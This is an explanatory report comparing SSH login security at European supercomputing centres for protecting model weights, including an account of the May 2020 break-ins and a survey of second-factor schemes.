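A project can limit its model checkpoints to a few accounts, but anyone who logs in to one of those accounts can read them. On LUMI, JUWELS and MareNostrum 5, users open a command line over SSH, usually with a key pair. The three centres differ mainly in where users register their keys and what else each centre checks at login.

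### A login with a key, step by step

Tatu Ylönen, a researcher at Helsinki University of Technology, designed SSH in 1995, and it later became an internet standard. The machine and the user each prove their identity to the other. The machine goes first, and the user's turn comes once the connection is encrypted, as FAU's *Secure system access with SSH* (2024), a set of slides from the university in Erlangen, sets out. In more detail, a login goes like this:

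1. The user's computer connects to the login node, which sends its own public key.
2. The user's SSH program compares that key with the copy it saved on an earlier visit. On a first visit it has no copy, so it displays a fingerprint (a short digest of the key) and asks whether to continue.
3. The two computers agree on a secret session key, which encrypts everything that follows. They also derive a session identifier, a value that is different for every connection.
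4. The user's computer names an account and offers a public key. The login node looks for that key in its list for the account.
5. If the key is on the list, the user's computer signs a message with the private key. The message contains the session identifier, the username and the public key. The user types the passphrase at this point, if the key has one.
6. The login node checks the signature against the public key and opens the session.

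The session identifier ties the signature to one connection, so someone who records the signature can't use it to log in later, and a fake login node can't pass it on to the real machine. A password isn't tied to a connection, so a fake login node could pass it on or save it for later use.

The second step is therefore important, but users tend to rush it. Strube and Benassou tell participants in their Jülich course to just answer yes when the question appears. The University of Stuttgart's *Using MareNostrum* lists the fingerprints of Barcelona's machines so that users can compare them before answering. This check matters more on MareNostrum 5 than on LUMI because new MareNostrum 5 users start with a password.

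### What the centre cannot see

A valid signature shows only that somebody used the private key, not who that was or how well the owner had protected the key.

The passphrase on a user's private key is the best-known thing that centres cannot check. Many users choose a weak one or none, according to NHR@KIT's *SSH Keys*, a guide from the national supercomputing centre in Karlsruhe. Advice to users also varies. Jülich Supercomputing Centre told JUWELS users in 2021 that a non-trivial passphrase was mandatory. LUMI asks for at least 8 characters and preferably 12, and FAU for at least 15. But *SSH Public Key Authentication*, an appendix to a book that teaches people to use MareNostrum 5, assumes that readers skip the passphrase "for convenience". NHR@KIT says its key portal enforces passphrase policies, but the portal receives only the public key, so it can do little more than state the rule.

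The centre also can't tell how many copies of a private key exist. The key is a small file, which people copy to a new laptop, include in a backup or leave on an office computer. According to NHR@KIT, people often keep the same key pair for many years and lose track of which systems they have used it on. FAU recommends a separate key pair for each computer, and advises users to treat any key on a compromised computer as stolen. A user who does this and loses a laptop can delete that laptop's public key and still log in from an office computer.

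### LUMI: keys from a portal only

LUMI does not accept passwords over SSH. According to LUMI's *SSH authentication*, all users need a key registered in MyAccessID or MyCSC, except Federation Platform users, who have certificates.

On an ordinary Linux server, users can also add keys themselves by writing them into the file `.ssh/authorized_keys` in their home directory. LUMI ignores keys added this way "for security reasons", according to *Exercises 1*, a set of questions and answers from a LUMI course in April 2026.

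If a machine accepted locally added keys, an intruder who got into an account for an hour, perhaps through an unlocked laptop, could add one and log in from anywhere a month later, even after the owner had replaced the original key. On LUMI, the intruder would also have to get into the owner's MyAccessID or MyCSC profile, where keys are registered. The centre also has one complete list of keys to search when it learns of a theft.

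A complete list also makes other rules possible. NHR@KIT, for example, revokes each key six months after the user adds it and doesn't let the user register it again. LUMI's instructions give no expiry date for registered keys, so a user can probably keep using the same key for as long as the account lasts.

The drawback of a portal is that changes take time to reach the machine. If LUMI takes as long to remove a key as to add one, a thief could keep using a stolen key for a couple of hours after the owner deletes it, which is more than enough time to copy an 80-gigabyte model. The owner would do better to phone the help desk and ask it to block the account.

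### JUWELS: keys with a "from" clause

JUWELS users also register their keys in a portal, JuDoor, but Jülich requires each key to have SSH's "from" option, which limits the addresses the key works from. The option is an old one, but according to NHR@KIT most people don't use it.

The user writes the clause in front of the public key before uploading it. The login node checks the address of each incoming connection against the clause and refuses the key if the clause doesn't cover that address. The clause is stored at the centre with the public key, so a thief who copies the private key can't remove it.

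In a version of the Jülich course for JURECA, another of the centre's machines, Strube and Khalfaoui-Hassani (2025) use the example address 93.199.55.163. They tell participants to "make it simpler" by replacing the second half, which gives 93.199.0.0/16. The "/16" means that only the first 16 of the address's 32 bits, its first two numbers, have to match. Each of the last two numbers can be anything from 0 to 255, so the clause allows 256 × 256 = 65,536 addresses instead of one.

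The wide clause is practical because internet providers often give home customers a new address from time to time, usually from the same range, and a clause with a single address could lock the user out within days. The wide clause still excludes all but one in 65,536 of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses of this type, so a thief who finds the private key in a stolen backup and tries it from a rented server abroad will almost certainly fail.

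The clause doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the user's laptop, because the connection then comes from the right address. It's also weak against anyone who can use another computer in the same address range. That computer may belong to a neighbour with the same internet provider or, if the user registered a campus range, to any student.

Course participants add a second range, 10.0.0.0/8, which covers 16.8 million addresses. Outsiders can't connect from these addresses, because organisations use them for internal networks and routers on the public internet don't carry them. The range lets users connect from a login node to the compute nodes running their jobs. But it also lets someone already inside Jülich's network under one account use a stolen key to log in to another.

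A research group with valuable weights could make the clause much narrower. If its members always connect through their institute's private network, which gives them a fixed address, they can register only that address. They would have to connect to that network first whenever they travel, but this is a small inconvenience for making a stolen key nearly useless elsewhere.

All this depends on JUWELS ignoring keys that users store on the machine, since otherwise anyone could add a second key without a clause. JUWELS presumably does ignore them, because Jülich's rule would have little effect otherwise. All this also depends on the JuDoor account being secure, because somebody with the user's login could register a new key with a clause they chose. According to Jupyter4NFDI, a German service for running notebooks in a browser, Jülich lets users protect their web logins with a second factor,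 but they have to switch it on themselves.

### MareNostrum 5: a password, and keys that users add themselves

Barcelona Supercomputing Center gives each new user a password, which the user must change on one of its transfer machines. The new password takes about five minutes to work everywhere. The user can then run a standard command that logs in once with the password and writes a public key into the authorized_keys file, so that later logins need only the key.

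According to BSC, a key may stop working on MareNostrum 5 if other people can write to the user's home directory or have any permission on the folder that holds this file. This rule prevents project members from adding keys to each other's accounts.

It doesn't help against an intruder who is already using the account, because they can add a key like any other user. Changing the password won't remove that key. The owner or the centre has to open the file and recognise the line that doesn't belong, which is hard if the file has collected keys from several laptops over the years.

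User-managed files also make it easy to share an account. LuxProvide, which operates Luxembourg's supercomputer MeluXina, forbids users to share access except to solve problems specific to one account. In that case, it tells users to authorise the other person's public key, through the service desk or the authorized_keys file, and never to share a private key. This is sensible because the owner can later remove that key without changing their own. But someone has to remember to remove it, and until then both people have the same access to the project's files.

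The file's one advantage over a portal is that users can revoke a key faster. Deleting a key from the file immediately blocks new logins with that key, whereas a change made in a portal must first be copied to the machine.

BSC used a more cautious method on its previous machine, MareNostrum 4. According to its instructions, users from PRACE, an earlier European access programme, uploaded their keys to a portal, and staff then checked each key and added it by hand during working hours. Manual checks would be slow for thousands of users, but perhaps not for the five who can read a valuable checkpoint.

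The table compares the three designs, leaving aside LUMI's certificates. The login instructions for LUMI and MareNostrum 5 contain no limit on source addresses.

| | LUMI | JUWELS | MareNostrum 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credential | Registered key | Registered key | Password from the centre |
| Where users add keys | MyAccessID or MyCSC | JuDoor | A file on the machine |
| Where a stolen key with no passphrase works | From any address | From addresses in its "from" clause | From any address |
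| What an intruder needs in order to add another key | The victim's portal login | The victim's JuDoor login | One session on the machine |

JUWELS has the strongest design of the three against a stolen key. LUMI and JUWELS are both clearly better than MareNostrum 5 at stopping an intruder from returning. A second factor could change this ranking, but only where the centre asks for it at the SSH login as well as on the web.

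### When a cluster accepts keys that it should ignore

The rule against local keys works only if every login node applies it. On 21 January 2026, the team that runs NEMO, a university cluster in Freiburg, announced that its login nodes had been accepting keys from users' own authorized_keys files as well as those in the central portal. *SSH Configuration Issue Fixed* (2026) attributes this to a misconfigured SSH service.

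NEMO had intended users to log in only with a password and a one-time code, or with a key from the portal. It had announced compulsory two-factor login more than two years earlier, in October 2023 (NEMO, 2023). According to bwHPC, the state's supercomputing programme, an ordinary portal key works for 12 hours after the user enters a one-time code and a password, and must then be unlocked again the same way. A key in a local file was outside this system, so it probably worked without a code for as long as the file existed.

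NEMO's operators didn't announce when the error began or whether anyone had exploited it. An error like this can go unnoticed for a long time because users with portal keys and users with local keys can all log in as usual.

This mistake is also easy to make. OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, has one setting for the file in which it looks for keys and another for a program that fetches keys from a central system. The first is on by default, so an administrator who sets up the second and forgets to turn off the first leaves both active. NEMO didn't explain which setting was wrong, but any centre with a portal could run into this after an upgrade or when it installs a new login node. An administrator can check for it in a few minutes by putting an unregistered key in a test account's key file on each login node and trying to log in with it.

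### What users share on a login node

The JUWELS Booster had four login nodes in 2021, each with 48 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. MareNostrum 5 has two public login nodes for its general-purpose partition and two for its GPU partition.

The people on a login node share its processors, memory, network connection and operating system. File permissions keep their data apart, but on a standard Linux system, any user can list the programs that others are running, including whatever they typed after the program's name, unless the administrators hide this. A password or access token typed there may be visible to everyone on the node.

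The shared operating system is the larger risk. If it has a flaw that lets an ordinary user gain administrator rights, an intruder with any account on the node, even one from an unrelated project, can act as any other user and read that user's files, including model weights. The intruder could also collect passwords as people log in. Users who log in with SSH keys expose much less, because they type the passphrase on their own computer and the private key stays there.

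A user's private key ends up on the supercomputer if the user copies it there to log in to another machine. After a security incident, TU Dresden's computing centre, ZIH, moved away all old private and public keys that it found on its systems. Under ZIH's *Security Restrictions*, users should ideally keep no private keys on the machine except for local use, and they must protect keys to other systems with a passphrase.

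### Agent forwarding

Some users forward an SSH agent to avoid copying their private keys, but this carries its own risk. An SSH agent is a program on the user's computer that keeps a private key unlocked, so the user types the passphrase only once. This makes long passphrases practical, and *SSH ergonomics*, a course from Karlsruhe, teaches people to use an agent. In FAU's example, the agent keeps the key for a day.

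Agent forwarding lets the login node use the SSH agent on the user's laptop. When the user connects from the login node to a second machine, the login node passes the signature request back to the laptop, where the agent signs it. The private key never leaves the laptop. But while the session is open, anyone with administrator rights on the login node can send requests through the same channel, and the agent will normally sign those too. That person can then log in as the user on every other machine that accepts the key. A passphrase doesn't help, because the user has already unlocked the key.

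FAU warns users on a slide, "Do not use agent forwarding!" It recommends connecting through a jump host instead. The user's own computer then carries out the second login through the first machine, which only passes encrypted data along and never gets access to the agent. ABCI's users also pass through a gateway to log in.

When a participant in the LUMI course asked how to move between nodes, *Exercises 1* recorded two different answers. The first recommended agent forwarding for reaching another login node, while the second ruled out SSH between any nodes.

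### Blocking connections to the outside

Barcelona Supercomputing Center prevents this kind of onward movement more bluntly. Users can connect to MareNostrum 5 from outside, but the centre allows no connections from the cluster to the outside world. Users on a login node can't even open an SSH session to the centre's own transfer machine, according to a tutorial from SIESTA, a materials simulation project. LRZ also disables outgoing SSH, and it blocks outgoing connections more generally on SuperMUC-NG, its large machine.

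An intruder on a Barcelona login node therefore can't use it to attack another centre. The block also helps against malicious software. AI projects install many packages written by strangers, and if one contains hidden code that looks for checkpoints, that code can read them with the user's permissions but can't send them out directly.

The block does little against a thief with a working password or key. Barcelona's users download their results by starting the transfer from their own computers, and a thief can download a checkpoint the same way. BSC stops any program that uses more than five minutes of processor time on a login node, but uploads and downloads on the transfer machines have no time limit. The block does force the thief to log in from outside to fetch the files, which gives the centre a source address and a time to look for in its logs.

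As an exception, Barcelona has two login nodes with outgoing internet access, reserved for its own staff and reachable only from its internal network or through a VPN. This is a reasonable compromise, but when the centre's staff train a model, as they did with ALIA-40B, the people who can access the weights may also be able to use those nodes.

At Jülich, the login nodes can reach the internet but the compute nodes can't. Strube and Benassou have participants first run their program on the login node to download a set of pictures and a small pretrained model, then submit the training job. In Barcelona, participants would have to download both elsewhere and copy them in. In the Stuttgart guide, users do this even for a common programming library.

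Jülich's arrangement is much more convenient for AI work and still stops a training job from sending the weights away directly. But a program on the login node can read the same files over the shared file system and upload them. Barcelona's rule is better for a project with unreleased weights, if the team can tolerate copying in every package and dataset.

Neither rule is completely effective against somebody who already has an SSH session, because SSH can carry other traffic inside its encrypted connection. This looks like any other SSH session to a firewall. The Jülich course teaches it as a routine way to view a training program's charts in a browser at home.

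### SSH to compute nodes

LUMI blocks SSH to its compute nodes, and users who need a command line there must request one through Slurm. Several users can share a compute node, and Slurm uses a Linux feature called control groups to confine each job to its own share of the processors and memory. A user who connected by SSH would be outside those limits, according to *Exercises 1*.

Slurm also can't manage programs that users start directly on a compute node. It still lists the node as idle and may allocate it to someone else, according to HPC Wiki's *SSH to Compute Nodes (Admin Guide)*. Jülich can be less strict about SSH because the smallest job in the course takes a whole node, so there are no other jobs on the node to disturb.

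The block on LUMI helps security somewhat, because an intruder can't get onto a node where another project's model is in memory, and Slurm records all work. It does little to stop someone from stealing a checkpoint from the shared file system.

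## What happened in the break-ins of May 2020?

In the first months of 2020, intruders used stolen SSH credentials to get into research computing centres in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and other countries. On some machines they also gained administrator rights, which gave them access to every user's files. Most of the affected centres closed within one week in May. In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), LRZ director Dieter Kranzlmüller dates the first hacks to the beginning of the year, so the intruders may have been inside some machines for months.

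### A week of closures

ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, went offline on Monday 11 May after its supplier, Cray/HPE, spotted traces of an attack that another site had warned it about, according to the *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020). The same day, the bwHPC programme in Baden-Württemberg took five clusters offline. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* lists them as ForHLR II and bwUniCluster 2.0 (both in Karlsruhe), Hawk in Stuttgart, BinAC and JUSTUS.

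On Thursday 14 May, LRZ blocked outside access to its machines, Jülich shut down JUWELS and two other systems, and Dresden closed its supercomputer, Taurus. The Swiss national centre also closed that day, according to CSCS (2020). By then a journalist at Der Spiegel had counted at least nine affected supercomputers in Germany. Jobs already on ARCHER and at LRZ kept running, but their owners couldn't log in to fetch the results.

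Some centres closed without having found an intruder. Staff at Isambard, a regional machine in the west of England, saw no evidence of access, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020), but they took it offline and made users change their keys. Sweden's NSC blocked logins to two clusters while details were scarce, and used the time to install updates.

| Centre or machine | Closed | Open again | What changed for users |
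|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 11 May | 21 May | New password and new SSH key, both needed at login |
| Two clusters, Karlsruhe | 11 May | Mid-June | No SSH keys until the centre had a second factor, by August |
| Balena, Bath | 13 May | 22 May | New university password for recent users |
| LRZ, near Munich | 14 May | After 4 June, at first only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | New passwords and keys |
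| CSCS, Switzerland | 14 May | By 27 May | Unspecified security measures |
| Taurus, Dresden | 14 May | After late May | New passwords and keys |

The closures also affected systems other than supercomputers. HZDR, a research centre near Dresden, closed SSH access to four systems for a week from 15 May and deleted users' keys from the site where its researchers store their code, according to its *Instance-wide removal of SSH public keys* (2020). RWTH Aachen University's *CLAIX-2018 contributes to the Sars-CoV-2 research* describes how a researcher modelling the spread of Covid-19 had to move his work to Aachen while Jülich's machines were unavailable.

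Replacing everyone's credentials was a large job. Self-service requests from ARCHER's users rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, mostly because all of them had to reset a password and upload a new key. Staff also changed the administrators' credentials, restored the machine's local file systems to their state before the intrusion, and scanned the other file systems for altered files.

Barcelona's place on the list is doubtful. Felix von Leitner, a German security researcher, wrote on his blog that a supercomputer there had also shut down, and the news site ZDNet repeated this in *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*. Someone in Spain also uploaded a sample of the intruders' software to a public malware database, but that person could have been at any Spanish institution. Barcelona Supercomputing Center doesn't appear to have confirmed or denied the report. Its *BSC-CNS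 Newsletter May 2020* describes coronavirus research on MareNostrum 4, but the machine could still have been offline for a few days.

### Eleven days at Bath

The most detailed inside account is *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026), a set of slides by the mathematician who led the response at the University of Bath. Bath's cluster, Balena, had 400 users, half of them students. The university had no plan for a security incident on the cluster.

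The first warning came at 23:23 on Monday 11 May, when the cluster's manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded an email about ARCHER with a vague subject line. Colleagues started work on it early the next afternoon and asked Davenport to take charge. By 16:16 they had identified one account with onward access to Balena, and at 18:07 Davenport approved a block on outgoing connections, although nobody had yet seen signs that an intruder had administrator rights. On Wednesday the system administrator concluded that the intruders had compromised Balena, and at 15:27, forty hours after the first email, told its users that it was offline. Some of the delay had mundane causes, such as the university's mail system treating messages about the incident as spam, which Davenport discovered on Wednesday morning.

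Bath used one password for nearly everything, so a stolen Balena password might also open its owner's email. Davenport writes that standard practice would have been to make all 25,000 users at the university change their passwords. But students were due to sit online exams for the first time the following Monday, and no IT staff were on campus because of the pandemic, so he limited the change to people who had been active on Balena between 3 and 15 May. This was a reasonable gamble, although the intruders had also reached a general Linux service at the university. Davenport admits that the team should have been clearer about which users were at risk.

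Reopening was also risky. Balena ran an old version of Linux, and the company that had assembled the machine had gone out of business. The administrator tried to move it to a newer version but had trouble with the file system, which came from a different supplier. On 20 May the team still didn't know how the intruders had gained administrator rights, so it couldn't be sure that the newer version would keep them out either. The team decided to patch the old version and reopened Balena on 22 May.

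Davenport is most critical of how slowly warnings travelled. By his account, news of the attack went from Jülich to Cray's German office, then to Cray's British office, and then to ARCHER in Edinburgh. If that is right, Jülich knew that something was wrong at least three days before it shut down its own machines, and Edinburgh heard from a supplier rather than from another centre. Within Britain, the regional centres shared what they knew mainly among themselves. Bath was included through Isambard, but Davenport says universities outside the group were "much worse off".

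### Why one stolen login led to others

In a 21 May statement quoted in Duo's *stolen credentials behind supercomputing attacks*, LRZ said that intruders had taken over accounts on outside systems where users' private keys had no passphrase, and that a software error then let them turn an ordinary login at LRZ into administrator rights.

The keys gave access to so many machines because researchers often have accounts on several. Davenport describes how people start on their university's cluster and work up to regional, national and European machines, and the heaviest users keep accounts on as many as they can. They move data between these machines all the time, and many had put a private key on one cluster so that they could connect from there to another. An intruder on the first cluster could copy that key and, if it had no passphrase, use it immediately.

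An attacker can't tell from a key file alone which machines accept it, but SSH keeps other files beside it. One lists the machines that the user has connected to. Another, which users write to save typing, can hold the address and username for each machine. Davenport describes these two files as just what an attacker would want.

Administrator rights made this much worse, because the intruders no longer depended on one user's carelessness. *Security precautions due to recent HPC intrusions abroad* (Engström, 2020), a message to NSC's users, reports that the intruders recorded the credentials of people who connected onward from a compromised machine. Even a passphrase gave little protection to users who typed it on such a machine.

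Dresden's computing centre, ZIH, also found that the attack spread through direct SSH connections between centres, and it cut those connections. Under the rules ZIH introduced afterwards, users can log in only from the campus or through its private network, and they can't open an SSH session from ZIH's machines to anywhere outside the campus.

NSC gave different advice, which suggests that centres had not settled on good practice. Engström told users to use agent forwarding between clusters instead of storing private keys on them. But agent forwarding is unsafe when an intruder has administrator rights, as the intruders did on several machines in May 2020.

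Davenport concludes that "the SSH ecosystem isn't fit for this hostile environment". He thinks it was suited to attackers who listened to the network from outside. The weakness in 2020 was that each centre trusted keys that people stored on other centres' machines. As far as anyone has reported, the attackers did not break the encryption.

### Was it about cryptocurrency?

On 15 May, the security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, published a report on two incidents. According to SecurityWeek's *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers*, the team said the purpose was cryptocurrency mining, which means using computers to earn digital money. The intruders had made some machines mine the currency Monero, and in one case had set the mining to run only at night, when fewer people would notice. Most press reports repeated this explanation.

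EGI's team was more careful than the headlines, writing that its two incidents "may or may not be correlated". *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020), by the security firm Cado Security, describes mining in the first incident and stolen credentials, with software for hiding the intruders' tracks, in the second. The evidence from Britain fits the second incident. On the night of 13 May, Bath received digital fingerprints of two files that an intruder had left on a British machine, and one of them matches a fingerprint in Cado's list of track-hiding programs. Cado still thought the two incidents were linked, because both involved logins from the same compromised computer at a university in Kraków, and it leaned towards a financial motive.

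A few days later, EGI (2020) described mining software only "in some instances". Engström's message says that the intruders both mined and collected credentials.

Davenport doubts that mining was the real purpose and thinks it "might well be camouflage", although the slides contain no direct evidence for this. Another theory at the time was espionage against Covid-19 research. Kranzlmüller found that implausible, because LRZ had no major coronavirus projects when the first hacks occurred and scientists would publish the results anyway. He called all the explanations "mere theories" and said there was no evidence for reports that the attacks came from China. Some logins did come from Chinese networks, but the intruders were using other people's compromised computers, so the logins are weak evidence of where the intruders were.

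Intruders clearly mined cryptocurrency on some machines. Mining is a weaker explanation for the break-ins at places like Bath, where Davenport reported preparatory work by the intruders but no sign of its purpose. The theft of credentials is consistent with either mining or spying, because miners and spies both want access to as many machines as possible.

It is just as uncertain which software flaw the intruders used. Cado's post points to a Linux flaw first catalogued in 2019, but its source is an anonymous administrator on a discussion site, who wrote only that the intruders were "possibly" using it. Davenport believes nobody had yet published or fixed the flaw, and says the "UNCLAS community" (people without access to classified information) still doesn't know what it was, which leaves open the possibility that a government agency does. Cado and Davenport could also both be right, but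 about different machines, since the administrator thought the intruders might have more than one method.

### Did the intruders take data?

LRZ said on 21 May that it had so far found no evidence that anyone had read or changed ordinary users' data. Two weeks later, police and prosecutors were still examining whether the intruders had stolen or falsified any of it, according to LRZ (2020). Davenport told the University of Bath's leadership on 19 May that there was "no evidence (either way)" of whether anything had been taken.

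Davenport's wording is more informative. The intruders had administrator rights and a program that removed their traces from log files, so a clean log on an affected machine proves very little. A centre would need records on a separate system that the intruders couldn't reach, such as network traffic measurements.

Kranzlmüller said LRZ would notice at once if somebody moved large amounts of data out without arranging it first. This is some reassurance about the theft of a whole archive, but less about model weights, because 80 gigabytes is a modest download for a supercomputer user. He also argued that outsiders would struggle to use research data because they are so specialised, but this doesn't hold for model weights.

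### Closures and break-ins in 2026

Several European centres closed their login nodes in 2026 because of newly published software flaws, without waiting for signs of an intruder. On 30 April, EPFL's computing service in Lausanne disabled all its login nodes after the disclosure of a critical Linux flaw, though it had no confirmed evidence that anyone had compromised data (SCITAS, *Security Incident*, 2026). Norway's centre restricted logins the same morning and had three supercomputers patched and running again by the evening (Sigma2, *Security incident, copy.fail*, 2026). In July, the Dutch-speaking university in Brussels closed its clusters for a weekend and found no indication of a breach (VUB-HPC, 2026). Later that month, CINECA suspended access to Leonardo and its other clusters late one evening (Cineca, *Temporary suspension of access to Leonardo, G100, Pitagora, EFGW login nodes*,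 2026).

These closures are a sensible response to what went wrong at LRZ, where a flaw let an attacker with one stolen login access the whole machine. But they work only after someone has published the flaw. If Davenport is right about 2020, no flaw had been announced, so sites would not have known to close.

There were confirmed break-ins outside Europe in 2026. *Cause of breach on SA’s supercomputer revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that one affected South Africa's Lengau supercomputer in late May, and that the science minister blamed weaknesses in the ageing system, whose suppliers no longer fully supported some of its parts. Balena had been in a similar condition.

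The closest parallel to the 2020 break-ins is the intrusion at Japan's Fugaku in November. RIKEN found signs that the intruders had taken 430 private keys that users had stored on the machine for connecting to other institutions, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、他機関につながる秘密鍵430件に持ち出しの痕跡* (2026).

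## How does a second factor work on an SSH login, and which European centres require one?

In May 2020, a private key without a passphrase was enough to get into an account. If the centre requires a second factor, a thief with the key still needs something else, usually the owner's phone. Karlsruhe, Aachen, LRZ and the Max Planck Society's computing facility now require one. The login instructions for LUMI and MareNostrum 5 don't mention a second factor for an ordinary SSH session, and it isn't clear what Jülich requires.

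### Computing the code

Most centres use one-time codes from a phone app. The usual method is an open standard from 2011 called TOTP (time-based one-time password), according to NFDI Jupyter's *2-Factor authentication*. It works like this:

1. When the user sets up the app, the centre's server creates a random secret and displays it as a QR code. The phone scans the code, and from then on the phone and the server both hold the secret.
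2. At login, the phone counts the 30-second intervals since the start of 1970. At noon UTC on 5 December 2026, the count was 59,882,400.
3. The phone puts the secret and the count through a keyed hash, a function that mixes them into a long number. Nobody can predict that number without the secret, or work back from it to the secret.
4. The phone cuts the number down to six digits, and the user types them.
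5. The server does the same calculation and compares the results.

As a formula, with HMAC as the name of the keyed hash:

`code = Truncate(HMAC(secret, floor(time / 30))) mod 1,000,000`

The Max Planck Computing and Data Facility (MPCDF) gives its settings in MPCDF's *Two-factor authentication (2FA)*. It uses a hash called SHA-1, whose output is 160 bits long. The last four bits determine which 31 bits the phone keeps, and the last six decimal digits of that 31-bit number are the code. (SHA-1 is too weak for signing documents, but the known attacks on it don't help anyone predict these codes.)

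The phone needs no internet connection, only a clock that is roughly right. Servers can accept codes from neighbouring intervals in case the clock is a little off. An older method, HOTP, uses a count of the codes the device has produced instead of the time. Ubuntu's *Two factor authentication with TOTP/HOTP* explains that if the user generates codes without using them, the device gets ahead of the server, and eventually somebody has to reset it.

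### What a code stops and what it doesn't

Buchmüller, Raffeiner and colleagues report in *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security*, Karlsruhe's account of its response, that the intruders of 2020 collected password hashes, command histories and the database files of password managers as well as SSH keys. There were hints that they had also tried to crack passphrases on separate machines. If every login had also needed a code, almost none of this would have been enough to open an account. Recording a code as the user types it is also of little use at Karlsruhe, which accepts each code only once, according to NHR@KIT's *Login*.

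One-time codes are weak against live phishing. An attacker sets up a fake login node, the user types a password and a code into it, and the attacker passes both to the real login node before the code expires. This works because the code doesn't depend on which machine the user is logging in to. *Weaknesses in TOTP-based 2FA for SSH and an out-of-band extension for automation*, from the operators of Discoverer, the EuroHPC machine in Bulgaria, points out that any server can display an identical prompt. The attacker gets only one session this way, but that is long enough to copy an 80-gigabyte model.

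A code also gives no protection once the session has started. An intruder who controls the user's laptop can wait for the user to log in and then download files through the open connection. An intruder with administrator rights on the login node doesn't need to log in as a user.

The protection also depends on keeping the secret separate from the password or key. Some people run the code app on the laptop they log in from, where the secret may be stored in an ordinary file. Discoverer's operators object that anyone who can read the user's home directory then gets both the SSH key and the secret. This is a good argument against keeping both on one laptop, but it doesn't apply to using a phone. LRZ requires a separate device and counts a printed list of codes as one, according to its *Access and Login to the Linux-Cluster*. LRZ probably can't tell when a user ignores this rule.

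The server's copies of the secrets need protection too. MPCDF encrypts them, and Karlsruhe put them on a dedicated server so that an intruder on its central identity servers wouldn't get every credential at once.

Users also lose their phones, and a thief may find it easier to get the second factor reset than to steal a code. At MPCDF, a user without a backup can request a reset with a username and password, and the account's contact person confirms it through an emailed link. A thief with the password could make the same request and hope that the contact person clicks without checking. At CSC, users who need a reset must prove their identity to the service desk, according to CSC's *Multi-factor Authentication*. This is slower but harder to abuse.

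### Hardware keys

FIDO2 is a standard for small devices, usually plugged into a USB port, that hold a private key and never release it. To log in over SSH, the user touches the device, which signs the login. As with any SSH key, a fake login node can't pass the signature on to the real one, so a hardware key protects against live phishing much better than a code does. It also makes agent forwarding safer, because an intruder who requests a signature has to wait for the owner to touch the device.

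OpenSSH has supported these hardware-backed keys since February 2020, three months before the centres closed, but centres have been slow to adopt them. According to bwHPC's *Registration/SSH*, bwUniCluster 3.0 and NEMO 2 accept them, but Helix, another cluster in the same state programme, does not. On those two clusters, a hardware-backed key opens a session without a password or code and lasts 720 days, compared with 180 days for an ordinary key. The longer period makes sense because an owner will probably notice that a device has been stolen but may not notice that a key file has been copied.

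If logging in takes only a touch of the device, someone who steals a laptop bag with the device inside may be able to get in, unless the owner has also set a passphrase, which NHR@KIT recommends. Discoverer's operators object to using one device as both the SSH key and the second factor, because its owner can lose both at once. This is a real weakness, but it matters less against remote intruders like those of 2020, who could not have picked up the device.

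A hardware key doesn't always bring these benefits. LRZ and MPCDF users can use a YubiKey, a common brand, but only to answer the ordinary prompt for a second factor. A fake login node can still pass that answer on to the real one. MPCDF is considering FIDO2 but has no date for it.

### How often centres ask

Most centres ask for a code once and then let the user connect without one for some hours. Asking at every connection would be stricter, but researchers may open dozens of connections a day, and many of their tools connect automatically.

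Karlsruhe built one of the earliest of these systems. When its clusters reopened in June 2020, it banned SSH keys altogether, which cut off scientists whose programs relied on them. It then took six weeks to add codes and key management to its registration portal. A login now works as follows:

1. The user connects with a registered key, and the login node asks the portal which of the user's keys are currently valid.
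2. The portal leaves the key off its list, so the login node refuses it and asks for a code and then a password.
3. If both are correct, the portal unlocks all of the user's keys for interactive work for one hour.
4. During that hour, new connections need only a key.

*2FA + SSH* (Lingenhöl 2023) describes the goal as preventing logins with stolen credentials. The design mostly achieves this, but a thief with a copy of the key can use it whenever the owner has recently logged in. This window lasts one hour at Karlsruhe and 12 hours on NEMO 2. If a user makes one full login each weekday, a stolen key works for 5 of the week's 168 hours at Karlsruhe and 60 on NEMO 2. A thief could find the window by trying the key every hour during the working day. Karlsruhe also limits connections to listed networks, mostly at German universities and research institutes, and to addresses its staff have approved.

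Ruhr-Universität Bochum waives the second factor for longer, but under stricter conditions. Users log in with a key and then complete a second-factor login in a browser. For the next 14 hours the key alone is enough, but only on the same login node and from the same internet address. A thief who used a stolen key from another address would still need the second factor.

MPCDF avoids the problem by refusing SSH keys on its gateways and all its supercomputers. Users log in with a password and a code, and can then keep that connection open for up to 12 hours and send later sessions through it. A thief would need access to the user's own computer to use the open connection.

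LRZ requires a second factor whether users log in with a password or a key. It "strongly" discourages keys because they can be stolen, and says most of its users log in with passwords. BinAC 2 and JUSTUS 2, two more clusters in bwHPC's programme, also require a code after a key. Their users manage their own key files, as on MareNostrum 5, but an intruder who adds a key on BinAC 2 or JUSTUS 2 would also need a code to log in with it.

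TU Darmstadt made the opposite choice to LRZ. Its *2FA at Lichtenberg HPC* (2025) announced a compulsory code for password logins and no change for key logins. The code protects against stolen passwords, but a copied key without a passphrase would still work, as it did in May 2020.

The table also draws on LRZ's *Two-Factor Authentication on SuperMUC-NG*, RWTH Aachen's *Manage SSH keys* and, for Aachen's starting date, RWTH Aachen's *MFA*.

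| Centre or machine | Second factor since | What opens a session | When the centre asks again | Lifetime of a registered key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe (HoreKa 2) | Summer 2020, on earlier machines | Code and password, then key alone | After 1 hour | 6 months |
| bwUniCluster 3.0 | Summer 2020, on its predecessor | Code and password, then key alone | After 8 hours | 180 days (720 if hardware-backed) |
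| NEMO 2, Freiburg | Late 2023, on its predecessor | Code and password, then key alone | After 12 hours | 180 days (720 if hardware-backed) |
| SuperMUC-NG, LRZ | 11 July 2023 | Password or key, plus second factor | Every login | No limit given |
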